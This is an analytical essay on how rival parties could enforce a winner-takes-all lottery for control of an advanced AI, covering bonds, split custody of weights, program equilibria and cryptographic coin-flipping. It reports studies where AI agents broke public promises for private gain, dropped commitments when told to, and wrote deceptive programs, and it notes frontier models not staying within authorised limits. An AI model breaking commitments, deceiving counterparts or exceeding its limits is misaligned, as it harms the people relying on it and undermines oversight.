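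The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficulty doesn't explain most of the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94% of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56% of suppliers'. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiating AI agents, offers a way to separate broken promises from confusion. It counts an agreement as abandoned only if an agent made a specific public commitment and then acted against it without warning, and it excludes cases where the agents misunderstood what they had agreed.

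In the main experiment, the researchers told the models only to maximise their own payoff. When they instead told the models not to break the contract first, or gave them incentives such as future dealings with the same partner, the breach rate fell to between 3% and 13%. The models' payoffs fell too, because much of their earlier advantage had come from cheating. B's agents might therefore honour a lost toss if B told them to, but after losing, B would still have to decide whether to give that instruction.

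Earlier models also broke promises in games with no future rounds. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six games for three to five players. In one, players decide how many fish to take from a shared lake, and the fish stock collapses if the total is too high. The researchers told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then let it choose its action in private.

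On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of these departures helped the group. Others benefited the model at the group's expense, which is the closest parallel to a loser that fights. The models did this in 38.4% of the cases where they could. In most cases, their written reasoning showed little sign that they had noticed they were breaking a promise.

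The researchers assigned the announcements in these games, and a model might take more care to keep a promise it had made itself. The prompt also told the models to maximise their outcome, which may have encouraged them to treat the announcements as irrelevant.

An agent willing to keep a promise can still be talked out of it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) describes tests in scripted workplace chats, where several people could tell an agent that a promise no longer applied. Larger models, and models that reason before they answer, dropped a promise when anyone told them directly that it no longer applied. Smaller models kept promises even after the person they had made the promise to released them from it. If B lost the toss, one of its engineers might be able to cancel the handover by telling the agent that A no longer expected it.

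## The case that binding devices can enforce either arrangement

Even a party that means to keep its word may lose control of the outcome, for example if one of B's engineers tells B's agent that A no longer expects the handover. A *commitment device* prevents a party from breaking a promise or penalizes it for doing so. If A and B set one up before the draw, the argument goes, the loser's later wishes stop mattering. A then has to judge the device, which may be easier than judging B's character.

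To make B accept losing the toss in the running example, a device has to impose a loss of at least 0.4 on B for fighting or reduce what B could win by fighting. It has to hold A to the same terms, because A might lose the toss, and because A may owe B a guaranteed minimum if A wins.

### Bonds and hostages

The simplest device is a bond. Before the draw, each side deposits something valuable with a third party and forfeits it for resisting the result. With a bond worth *K*, fighting is worth 0.4 − *K* to B, so a bond of 0.4 is enough. Unlike a floor, a bond doesn't use up any of the prize, because the third party returns it after the handover. A and B could therefore each post 0.4 and still draw for the whole system.

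A can easily check that B has made the deposit. It is harder to know that B would really lose it. If B fought and won, it might be strong enough to take its deposit back. B would then lose the bond only in the half of cases where it lost the fight, and the condition becomes

0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5*K* ≤ 0

so the bond has to be worth at least 0.8. Secret sabotage is another problem. Sabotage with a one in four chance of success was worth 0.225 to B. If the third party could prove B's guilt only a quarter of the time, it would take a bond of 0.9 to deter B.

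Few parties own anything outside the AI that is worth so much to them. Forethought points out that escrow, a deposit with a neutral party, cannot hold wealth that does not exist yet, so B could not use its future AI profits as a bond. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) compare devices that rule out a breach by design with schemes that detect and punish one. They warn that punishment falls short when a single breach can be enormously profitable, and they mention a $20 million loss from an exploit of this kind. Seizing a very powerful AI could be worth far more.

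A hostage is something one party values and puts where the other can harm it. Rulers once sent relatives to live at a rival's court. If A and B were states, B could put some of its data centres on A's territory. The hostage should be worth little to A, or A will have a reason to invent a breach and keep it. For the same reason, the third party should destroy a forfeited bond or give it to someone other than A.

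### Joint custody of the weights

A and B could also lock up the system by encrypting the weights and splitting the key so that neither can run the model alone, or by keeping the necessary chips in a building they both guard. Each side can test whether its part of the key is needed, but neither can easily show that it hasn't kept an earlier copy of the weights.

A compromise can leave this custody in place, but a lottery has to end it. If B holds half of the key and loses the lottery, it can keep its half and make A bargain for it. If a trustee also held a part, and any two of the three parts opened the file, the winner and the trustee could proceed without the loser. But A and B would have to trust the trustee not to sell its part to the loser. Sun and colleagues describe a similar weakness in mediators that vouch for other parties' software. A mediator can take a bribe to misreport at no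 risk if no single participant can prove it cheated.

Custody also stops constraining A if A can replace what is in the vault. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models bargaining between humans and AI systems, and one of its results applies to any supplier: however much a buyer depends on an input, the supplier gains no leverage from it if the buyer can get the same thing from identical competitors. If A could train a comparable system in six months, B could delay A by only six months by withholding its part of the key.

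### Building the terms into an AI

A and B could train the shared system to check the public result of the draw and, from then on, to accept instructions only from the winner. The loser would have less to hand over, and so fewer ways to obstruct.

Since both sides would take part in the training, each could watch for tampering. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey of ways AI systems could make binding promises, argues that parties of similar ability who build a system together can be fairly confident that none of them has secretly biased it. They can be less confident if one side's engineers are much better than the other's. Anyone with a copy of the weights could retrain the system to ignore the draw, so A and B would probably also need joint custody of the weights.

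Alternatively, each side could bind its own AI. Forethought suggests giving an AI system the authority to retaliate against a breach, even when retaliation no longer benefits its owner. The proposal is modeled on Dead Hand, a Soviet system for automatic nuclear retaliation, but an AI could answer a small breach with a small response. This would address a weakness of the repeated toss, in which B would rather accept a skipped toss than punish A for it.

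Forethought also proposes that a party authorise such a system to damage that party's own assets if the party breaks the deal. B could, for example, authorise an AI to erase B's best models if B resisted the handover. A loss worth 0.4 to B would be enough to deter B from resisting. But A would have to know that the AI would carry out the erasure, and Forethought concedes that A might be unable to tell. B might also have hidden a second set of models where the AI could not reach them.

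A simpler mechanism, such as a sensor connected to a switch, is easier to inspect, but it may not distinguish sabotage from a power cut. *Commitment and credibility* notes that automatic nuclear systems have come close to launching by mistake because of unforeseen conditions such as unusual weather. A device also deters only those who know about it, and the Soviet Union apparently told few outsiders about Dead Hand.

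### An enforcer that both sides build

The parties could instead build an enforcer together, one strong enough to punish either of them. Forethought imagines the United States and China creating an impartial military force controlled by AI systems that enforce their agreement. States have never managed this with people in charge, because an enforcer powerful enough to be credible is also the most valuable thing to capture. Forethought thinks an AI enforcer might be safer, since the two sides would design its motivations together and could in principle make them easy to verify and hard to change.

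Suppose the enforcer joins A's side if B refuses to accept a loss. With a floor of 0.1, B complies if its chance of winning a fight falls to one in eight, because 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1. With no floor, B complies only if it is certain to lose or if the enforcer can punish it afterwards. The enforcer must also be able to restrain A once A controls the shared system. It would therefore have to rival the most capable AI in existence, and A and B might fight over the enforcer instead.

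*Commitment and credibility* considers a more modest institution, an arbitrator that checks whether parties intend to keep their promises and leaves punishment to others. The arbitrator would need much more computing power than the AI systems it examined, and it would have to grow as they did. Nobody knows how much more it would need. Humans have billions of neurons, yet after years of work they still largely fail to understand how a small worm's 302 neurons produce its behaviour. The survey suggests that the need for so much extra computing power might be temporary, if the parties make most of their important agreements during an unstable early period.

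Mohseni raises a more basic objection, that binding institutions move the alignment question to the enforcer. A and B would need to know what the enforcer would do in situations their agreement does not cover. It would have the residual control that Przeworski thought no party should hold permanently.

### The ability to disable each other's systems

The parties could manage without an enforcer if each kept a way to disable the other's AI, which would make victory worth less. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Let *k* be the chance that the loser of a fight can still disable the shared system. With even odds, each side's payoff from fighting is 0.4(1 − *k*).

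This makes an equal split much safer. Even a party certain to win would expect only 0.8(1 − *k*) from a fight, which is no more than the half it gets under the split if *k* is at least 0.375.

A winner-take-all lottery gains much less. Unless *k* is 1, B still expects more than 0 from fighting after it loses the toss. B can also threaten to disable the system A has just won, and it has no share to protect. Before the handover, the parties could remove B's ability to disable the system, but A would then rule without that check.

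Such an ability is also hard to verify. B can't be sure it works without using it, and A's AI may find and repair the weakness B relies on. Katzke and Futerman (2024) warn in *The Manhattan Trap* that attacks on AI infrastructure could escalate. A state might judge that it could strike a rival's data centres or chip factories, for example with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and keep the war limited. If it were wrong, the device would have started a larger fight than the one it was meant to prevent.

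### Two programs and a public draw

Game theorists have worked out what parties could achieve with binding devices that work perfectly. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses the fact that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players do this, the programs cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched ends up worse off. The two identical programs therefore form a *program equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by submitting a different program.

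A and B could each submit the following program:

1. Compare the other side's program with this one. If they differ, fight.
2. If they match, wait for the public draw.
3. If the draw names your side, take control. Otherwise, stand down.

The draw could come from a randomness beacon, a public service that issues random numbers anyone can check. Suppose A has submitted this program and B is choosing what to submit.

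| B's program | Result | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as A's | Both follow the draw | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always fights | Both fight | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Accepts a win but fights after a loss | A's program detects the difference, and both fight | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Always stands down | A takes control | 1 | 0 |

B does best by submitting the same program, although this means giving up control if it loses.

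The result depends on B being unable to replace its program after losing. If B could, A's program would detect the change and fight, but B would still get 0.4 instead of 0. Something else has to stop B from changing the program or ignoring its output. Tennenholtz remarks that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to carry out their decisions. The theory shows what A and B could do if such authority existed, but not how to create it.

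Tennenholtz's theorem covers outcomes that players can reach by randomising separately. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) adds the shared random event that a lottery needs. In one of the paper's games, two players can each fight or relinquish. Both get 2 if both fight and 0 if both relinquish. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. When the players randomise separately, they sometimes both fight or both relinquish, and each can expect at most 3.125 in a symmetric arrangement. With a shared lottery over who relinquishes, each expects 5.

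The devices can run this lottery without an outsider. Each side submits a number between 0 and 1, and the devices add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If either side picks its number at random, with all values equally likely, the other cannot influence the result.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, in any two-player game with a finite number of moves, suitable devices can support every expected outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. In the running example, that minimum is 0.4. The theorem covers the plain coin toss and, if the game lets the parties share control, an equal split. But Kalai and colleagues describe their devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life, and leave open who would build them.

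Comparing programs word for word is also fragile, because two programs with the same purpose will defect against each other if their code differs slightly (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*). Another kind of program defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Mathematicians have shown that two copies of this program cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each seems to be stuck waiting for the other. Cooper and colleagues doubt that this would work for a large neural network, since it may be impossible to prove what such a network will do.

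Cooper and colleagues prefer programs that simulate each other. In an earlier design by Oesterheld, a program cooperates with a small probability without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and cooperates if the simulated opponent does. The small probability ensures that the nested simulations eventually stop. Cooper and colleagues add a shared sequence of random numbers, which lets the programs coordinate how deep the simulations go. Programs of this type can then support any expected outcome that gives every player more than its guaranteed minimum, including some that they could not support without the shared sequence. A public source of random numbers could therefore help A and B check each other's programs as well as choose a winner.

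In practice, A would probably see only part of what B's program does. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs with incomplete information about their opponents. In its prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible. The paper describes this as a danger, because AI systems meant to monitor one another might collude, but A and B could benefit from the added cooperation. Partly readable programs resemble Gauthier's translucent people, so A would not have to catch every cheat for honesty to be in B's interest.

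AI systems can write such programs themselves, though the programs may be deceptive. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models submitted programs as their moves, and both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged.

Readable programs might also help A set the right floor when it does not know how strong B is. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* describes devices that disclose private information only if certain conditions are met. B could reveal its true strength on the condition that A's program uses the information only to set the floor. A would then not have to give a weak B the same floor as a strong B.

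### Whether a device for one arrangement serves the other

A and B could turn the program above into a compromise by changing its last two steps so that each side takes half of the computing time instead of waiting for the draw. This suggests an objection to holding a lottery at all, since a device that can make B accept nothing should also be able to make B accept half. A and B could then choose whichever arrangement they valued more, without considering enforcement. They would split control if both were cautious, or hold the lottery if both had plans that needed the whole system.

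The objection is right about how strong the device must be at any one moment. The device must impose a penalty equal to a party's payoff from fighting minus its share.

| Arrangement | Smallest share | Penalty needed at even strength | Penalty needed if its holder's chance of winning is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 0 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| Draw between 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.32 |
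| Equal split | 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 |

But the device also has to last. If A becomes too strong to attack once it takes control, a winner-takes-all lottery needs enforcement only until the handover. A compromise needs it for as long as either side might become strong enough to take everything. A device with a 1% chance of failing each year would have a 99.7% chance of surviving a three-month handover, but only about a 60% chance of surviving 50 years. The yearly risk would probably grow as AI improved and both sides found new ways around the device. A guarded vault might therefore be good enough for a lottery but not for a compromise.

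A lottery with a floor can need both kinds of enforcement. If B receives its floor before the handover, as money or chips, the device doesn't have to bind A afterward. If the floor is a share of what the system later produces, the device has to keep binding A, which by then controls the best AI. The floor makes it easier to hold the loser to the result, but it can give the winner a lasting obligation.

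The terms of a lottery are also simpler to check than those of a compromise, which produces new disputes for as long as it lasts. For a lottery, a device only has to establish who won and whether that party has control. *Commitment and credibility* expresses doubt that simple automatic mechanisms could represent most of the contracts that parties would want. An AI enforcer could interpret more complicated terms, but the parties would find the enforcer itself harder to verify than a simple mechanism.

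The objection also fails because some devices suit only a compromise. If each party can disable the other's systems, that protects an equal split, but it gives the loser of a winner-takes-all toss a way to attack the winner. Forethought's proposal of balanced growth with retaliation also needs both parties to remain strong.

An imperfect device can still be worth having. Let *g* be the probability that the device fails before the handover, in which case the loser fights. Each side then expects

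0.5(1 − *g*) + 0.4*g* = 0.5 − 0.1*g*

from a winner-takes-all toss. Even a device that fails half the time gives each side 0.45, compared with 0.4 from fighting immediately. The danger is a device that only one side can escape. If it always holds A, A should sign only if it is at least two thirds sure that the device will hold B too, the same threshold as when A had to rely on B's word. Before A agrees to a device, it should therefore worry less about whether the device is perfect than about whether B knows a way out that A does not.

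### Building the devices early

The parties also have to agree on the devices, and the terms they can get depend on when they bargain. Before the draw, either side could lose, so both gain from a device that would bind the loser. Once B has lost the draw, it has no reason to help build one.

A device that protects the loser's floor must also be set up early, because A has reason to accept limits on what it may do as the winner only while B is strong enough to refuse the lottery and fight.

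Mohseni finds the same problem between humans and AI. In a two-period model, humans can halt the move to a more capable and independent AI, and they do so if they expect too little from the next agreement, even when some later division would have left both sides better off. A device that committed the AI to such a division would prevent this loss. But its terms would reflect the balance of power when the parties built it, so Mohseni recommends building it while humans can still halt the transition. The device would also have to bind an AI that might later be smart enough to get around it.

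Haste is also risky, because the parties would have to rely on untested devices. *Commitment and credibility* suggests that early advanced AI systems may be too opaque to make credible promises. Later ones might redesign themselves to be more transparent so that they could make better deals. The most trustworthy devices may therefore arrive only after one side has lost the leverage to insist on them. Bonds, split keys and guarded buildings are available sooner because they do not require anyone to understand how an AI works internally.

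Forethought is unsure whether agreements between major powers could hold, but is more hopeful than not. It suggests combining several devices so that one can compensate for another's weaknesses. It also worries that the people in charge may reject the most promising devices because they seem too strange.

### What exists in late 2026

Katzke and Futerman argue that states could verify a ban on projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly every mental task. Such a project would look very different from civilian AI and would be separate from the wider economy, and verification has historically succeeded under these conditions. A and B would find verification harder, because a public assistant or a tool for repairing software is a civilian product. Inspectors would have to check how each side used the system as well as whether it existed.

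Hardware checks could help with this. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training. Inspectors could later compare the snapshots with the developer's account of what it had trained. During a handover, this might reveal that B was secretly training a rival system, provided the inspectors knew where B's chips were.

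Cryptography can prove which model produced a given output without revealing the model. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that this worked for networks up to the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but made them 10 to 20 times slower to run. Such a proof could show A that B was running the model they had agreed on, but not that the model would honour a lost toss. Duclaux and colleagues come closer to proving how a program will behave, and a computer checked their proofs, but the programs they studied are far simpler than a frontier model.

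Political agreements have not provided the missing enforcement. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's report *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Auditors could tell A whether B's laboratory followed its own rules, but a voluntary accord would not force B to give up control of an AI.

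The same month, the United States and China announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a continuing dialogue (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Regular contact might help each government tell an accident from an attack, which matters if either relies on automatic retaliation. They would still need to negotiate inspections, deposits or joint custody to enforce a lottery between them.

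Another obstacle is that some devices depend on an AI's own reliability, and developers reported in 2026 that their frontier models do not reliably stay within authorised limits. A and B would have little reason to let such a model carry out the draw unless they could also stop it from outside.

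## Can the losers trust the draw?

Anyone who enforces a lottery's result has to know what it was. If B can plausibly claim that A rigged the coin, auditors, governments and whoever holds B's bond may not know which side is breaking the agreement. B may even believe the claim, since A had a strong motive to cheat. Cryptographers have studied this problem for more than 40 years, and much of their work would help two rivals who share no trusted referee.

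### What a fair draw requires

Nobody should be able to stop a draw for control, predict or influence its result, or credibly deny that result afterwards. *SoK* (Choi, Manoj and Bonneau, 2023) surveys methods for producing public random numbers and compares how well they resist prediction and manipulation.

A party that can predict the draw gains even if it cannot change the result. Suppose B secretly knows how the coin will land before it signs the agreement. It signs if it will win and fights if it will lose, so its expected payoff is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. A averages 0.2, because it gets nothing from the lottery when B signs and 0.4 from the fight when B refuses. A also averages 0.2 when it keeps its word and B does not.

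An ordinary coin toss gives the parties little protection against cheating. The coin may be weighted, the person tossing it may have practised controlling the result, and only the people in the room see it land. A video is weak evidence when both sides own AI that could fake one. Even honest officials can get a physical draw wrong. In the American draft lottery of December 1969, officials mixed the capsules holding the birth dates so poorly that men born late in the year were more likely to get an early call-up number.

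A computer belonging to one of the parties is no better. Party A could count 1, 2, 3 and so on, encrypt each number with a secret key, and publish the results as random. Choi and colleagues point out that A would know all of these numbers in advance, while nobody without the key could tell them from truly random ones, so Party B's statistical tests would find nothing wrong.

### Tossing a coin by telephone

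*Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) shows how two people who distrust each other can toss a coin without meeting. Its example is a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and need to decide who gets the car. If Bob calls heads over the phone and Alice tosses the coin, he can't check whether she reports the result truthfully.

In the simplest version, Alice picks a whole number and puts it through a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. She sends Bob the output, and he guesses whether her number is even or odd. Alice then reveals the number, and Bob repeats the calculation to check that she has not switched it.

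This works only if the output gives Bob no clue about whether the number is even or odd, and Blum was not sure that such functions exist. His full method relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers:

1. Bob multiplies two secret 80-digit primes and sends Alice the product, *n*.
2. Alice squares a random number, divides by *n* and sends Bob the remainder.
3. The numbers that would give this remainder fall into two groups of equal size. Bob guesses which group Alice's number came from.
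4. Alice reveals her number, and Bob checks it.

Bob cannot beat even odds however powerful his computer is, because both groups fit what he has seen. Alice can cheat only by finding a number in the other group that gives the same remainder as hers, and having both numbers would let her factor *n*. Blum assumed that 1,000 Cray-1 supercomputers could not factor *n* in five years. Researchers factored a 160-digit number of this type in 2003. That was too late to affect a toss in 1981, but a party with better mathematics than its rival could cheat this way.

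The modern version, *commit-and-reveal*, uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse. A and B could use it as follows:

1. Each side picks a long random number and keeps it secret.
2. Each side publishes the hash of its name and number together.
3. Once both hashes are public, each side reveals its number, and anyone can check it against the hash.
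4. They add the two numbers. A wins if the sum is even, and B wins if it is odd.

If A's number ends in 7 and B's ends in 4, the sum is odd and B wins. Either side can make the toss fair by choosing its own number at random, as with the devices that Kalai and colleagues describe. Without the hashes, a side that saw the other's number before choosing its own could pick one that won.

The numbers have to be long because otherwise B could hash every possible number and see which one matched A's hash. The names are needed because without them A could copy B's hash, wait for B to reveal its number, and then reveal the same one. A number added to itself is always even, so A would win every time.

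### The party that reveals last

Suppose A reveals its number first. B can now add the two numbers and see that it has lost. If B stays silent, blames a network failure and gets a fresh toss, its chance of winning rises to

1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4

With two fresh tosses, the cheater's chance of winning would be 7/8. Choi and colleagues call this the last-revealer attack and note that nobody can tell it apart from an honest participant going offline.

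In a winner-takes-all lottery, one forced retoss lowers A's expected payoff to 0.25. A would do better to fight, so it should not sign if it expects a forced retoss. The floors that keep a loser from fighting also reduce what a cheat can gain from the draw. With floors of 0.4, A would still expect 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.45.

A and B could agree that a party that stays silent forfeits. B would then gain nothing by hiding a loss, but A would gain by blocking B's number. If A can do this with probability *j*, A's chance of winning is 0.5 + 0.5*j*. B should therefore refuse to sign if it thinks *j* is above 0.2, because B's chance would be below 0.4.

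A could also receive B's number and deny having received it. In Blum's protocol, both sides sign their messages so that a judge can demand the messages and order either side to finish the toss. A computer could apply his rules for the judge. Rival states have no such court, but they could post their numbers on several public sites and ask witnesses to record the times. If B's number never appeared, the witnesses might not know whether B had withheld it or A had cut B's connection.

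Some systems take a deposit from each participant and keep it if the participant does not reveal. If B lost a winner-takes-all toss, a new toss would give it an expected gain of 0.5, so the deposit would have to be worth at least 0.5 to B. B would also lose the deposit if a genuine outage stopped it from revealing, which gives A another reason to cause an outage.

### Cleve's limit

A cleverer exchange of messages cannot fully solve this problem, as Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved. Suppose two parties exchange messages over *r* rounds, and that when both are honest they reach the same result with a probability of at least 1/2 + ε. Then at least one of them has a way of cheating that biases the other's result by at least

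ε/(4*r* + 1)

The bias is how far a result's probability is from one half. If honest parties always agree, ε is 1/2 and the formula becomes 1/(8*r* + 2).

| Rounds of messages | Smallest possible bias | Probability of the favoured result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.012 | 51.2% |
| 100 | 0.0012 | 50.12% |

The proof starts from each party's need for a fallback result in case the other stops responding. Before the parties exchange any messages, their fallbacks are independent and match only by chance. By the end they usually match, so some message along the way must make a match more likely. A party can exploit this by checking its own fallback before deciding whether to continue or quit. Cleve describes 4*r* + 1 ways to cheat by quitting and shows that their average bias is at least ε/(4*r* + 1), so at least one of them must achieve at least that much bias.

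The table shows only limits that no method can beat, and for a long time actual methods did much worse. In a method Cleve describes, the parties toss many coins and the majority decides. A party that quits spoils only one toss, which matters only when the vote is close, so the bias is roughly 1/√*r*, or around 0.1 with 100 rounds. Beimel, Omri and Orlov report in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* that the best known methods had a bias of this size for more than two decades.

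A small bias would not keep A and B from using a lottery. If B could raise its chance of winning to 51%, A would still expect 0.49, well above its fighting payoff. In Cleve's theorem, bias also includes a party's ability to make itself lose, which is all a party can do by staying silent under the forfeit rule. Forfeits are therefore consistent with the theorem, but they leave A and B arguing over who was silent.

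Cleve extends the result to any group in which at least half of the members may be cheating. With *s* members and *c* communication channels, the smallest possible bias is ε/(4*rsc* + 1). If fewer than half are cheating, some methods can make the bias negligible. A and B can't rely on these methods on their own, because a single cheat is half of the group. They need honest outsiders or some other assumption, such as a limit on how fast anyone can compute.

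### Random numbers from outsiders

The simplest outsider is a single organisation that publishes random numbers on a schedule. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, does this with its randomness beacon. Users cannot rule out that someone inside the agency knows the numbers early or chooses them. Two American companies might accept that risk, but a Chinese laboratory that lost the draw to an American one could obviously complain that a US agency could have rigged it.

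The drand beacon divides the job among many operators, who each hold part of a secret key. In each round, more than half of them use their parts together to sign a message containing the round number and the previous output. The hash of the signature is the new random number. Only one valid signature exists for each message, so the operators cannot pick a result they like.

Choi and colleagues warn that if enough of the beacon's operators pooled their parts of the key, they could work out every future number, perhaps without anyone noticing. If they helped B, it could propose a draw date on which it knew it would win. The beacon also stops if half of the operators go offline.

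Physicists in Colorado have built a beacon that relies on quantum mechanics as well as on several independent operators. Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024), in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*, describe how it works:

1. The University of Colorado publishes the test it will apply to the data.
2. NIST sends entangled photons (particles whose measurements are linked) to two stations about 110 metres apart. Each station chooses at random how to measure its photon and records the outcome before a signal travelling at the speed of light could bring news of the other station's choice.
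3. After 15 million trials, which take about a minute, the university tests whether the outcomes were unpredictable enough.
4. If they were, the university commits to the data and waits for the next drand number, which it uses to turn the outcomes into 512 random bits.

The operators record each step in linked chains of hashes. To change an old entry without detection, one operator would have to rewrite the others' records too. The service began in October 2023 and produced a number in 7,434 of its first 7,454 attempts. A dishonest operator could fake a failure, but the university has to report a failed test before drand publishes its number, when nobody should know the final result.

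The photon source and detectors could come from an untrusted supplier, because the test would expose outcomes that someone had fixed in advance. But users have to trust that the recording equipment records results accurately, that the stations choose their measurements independently, and that the operators measured the distances and delays correctly. They measured the distances with a tape measure. A foreign government would also be relying on two American institutions, the university and the NIST laboratory, both in Boulder, and on equipment it could not inspect.

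### Slowing the draw down

A *verifiable delay function* is a calculation that takes a long time to do but little time to check. Extra computers do not speed it up, because each step needs the result of the one before. A common design squares a number over and over.

A and B could each publish a number before a deadline, hash the two together and put the result through a delay function that takes a day. B would have to choose its number without knowing whether that number would win. There would be no secret to reveal later, so neither side could gain by staying silent. Choi and colleagues explain that the result is fair even if every participant except one is cheating. Cleve's limit does not apply because it relies on cheats being able to work out their fallback before deciding whether to quit, and here nobody can work out the result in time.

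Delay functions can also serve as a backup for commit-and-reveal. In a *timed commitment*, each side commits to its secret number in a form that others can force open with a day of computing. If both sides reveal, they get the result immediately. If B stays silent, A can still recover B's number, but B will have known the result for a day before A does.

Some delay functions, such as repeated squaring, can be computed quickly by anyone who knows certain secret numbers used in the setup, so A and B would have to generate these numbers safely or choose a design without them. Choi and colleagues also caution that the security assumptions are fairly new and that few systems use delay functions in practice.

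| Method | What A and B have to trust | What happens if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Commit-and-reveal | Nobody can break the hash, and both sides will reveal | A cheat can switch numbers or force a new toss |
| NIST beacon | One US agency and its security | Someone can predict or choose the result |
| drand | More than half of the operators are honest and online | Someone can predict the result or stop the draw |
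| Colorado quantum beacon | The recording equipment, the measurements and the operators | Someone can fake the result |
| Delay function | Nobody is much faster than expected or knows a shortcut | The last party to choose a number can pick a winning one |

### When one side has better AI and hardware

A party with faster chips can finish a delay function early. *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* (Shang and Chen, 2026) estimates that specialised hardware runs two to ten times as fast as a basic implementation. If the delay is *T* on an ordinary computer and a party's hardware is δ times as fast, that party knows the result *T*(1 − 1/δ) before everyone else.

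To rig the draw, B has to finish the calculation after seeing A's number and before the deadline for submitting its own. The table assumes that this window is ten minutes. Once both sides have submitted their numbers, B can't change the result, even if it learns it early.

| Delay on an ordinary computer | Speed advantage needed to rig the draw | Head start for a party ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
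| 2 hours | 12 times | 1.8 hours |
| 24 hours | 144 times | 21.6 hours |
| 1 week | 1,008 times | 6.3 days |

A longer delay makes the draw harder to rig, but it also gives the faster side more time to act on the result in secret. If B found out a day before A that B had lost, it could hide a copy of the weights while A's guards were still relaxed.

The danger rises abruptly once B is fast enough. B could then test ten possible numbers at the same time on ten machines and submit one that wins. The chance that at least one of the ten numbers wins is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%.

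Shang and Chen suggest making the delay so long that cheating costs more than it earns. In their example, the attacker is three times faster than everyone else and pays five cents a second for computing, so each dollar of the prize requires another minute of delay. A $100 prize would need 100 minutes, and a $1 billion prize about 1,900 years. A and B therefore cannot rely on cost to deter cheating, and have to choose a delay that the faster side could not beat at any price.

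A mathematical discovery could be worse than fast chips, because A might have no warning of it. *On the Computational Complexity of Coin Flipping* shows that any coin toss at a distance has to depend on some problem being hard to compute. B's AI might find an easy way to solve that problem, and B could keep it secret. B could then, for instance, find two numbers with the same hash, one even and one odd, and reveal whichever one won B the toss.

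B's AI might also attack the people and machines involved in the draw. If all the operators of a beacon run the same software, one undiscovered flaw could expose most of their keys. A's own checks of the lottery software may miss flaws that B's AI could find. Systems that depend on an honest majority have failed before. Choi and colleagues cite the $625 million hack in 2022 of Ronin, a network linked to the game Axie Infinity.

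### A draw for two rivals

A and B can protect themselves by combining several sources, so that a cheat has to defeat all of them. They would first publish the full rules, including which results count as a win for A and what happens if a beacon fails. They would also choose seven witnesses, such as universities in different countries, and each write their own software to check the result. The draw could then go as follows:

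1. At noon, each side publishes the hash of its name and a secret number.
2. At 12:10, each side splits its number into seven encrypted parts and gives one to each witness. Any four witnesses can rebuild the number, but three cannot. A published proof lets everyone check that the parts are genuine.
3. At 1:00, drand and the Colorado beacon publish the random numbers specified in the rules.
4. At 1:10, A and B reveal their numbers. If either has not done so by 1:20, the witnesses rebuild the missing one.
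5. Everyone hashes the four numbers together and puts the result through a 24-hour delay function. A wins if the output is even, and B wins if it is odd.

B cannot cheat on its own in the ways described so far. It has to commit before seeing A's number, and it does not yet know whether it has lost when it has to reveal its own. If B stays silent, the witnesses can open its number.

Help from the beacons' operators would not be enough, because B would still not know A's number. Four corrupt witnesses could tell B A's number, but only after B had committed to its own. The Colorado operators could then fake one number after another until B had a winning combination. This would require corrupt witnesses, corrupt operators, advance knowledge of drand's number and a way to beat the delay function.

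B would probably do better to steal A's number before noon. It could then choose its own number to win the draw, but it would still have to know what both beacons were going to publish and compute the delay function in time. A can make theft harder by generating its number shortly before the deadline with something B's AI cannot hack, such as an ordinary die. A hundred rolls have more than 2²⁵⁶ possible outcomes, which is enough.

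The parties could also exchange sealed paper copies of their numbers in person. A party that had broken the hash function would then have to swap the paper as well.

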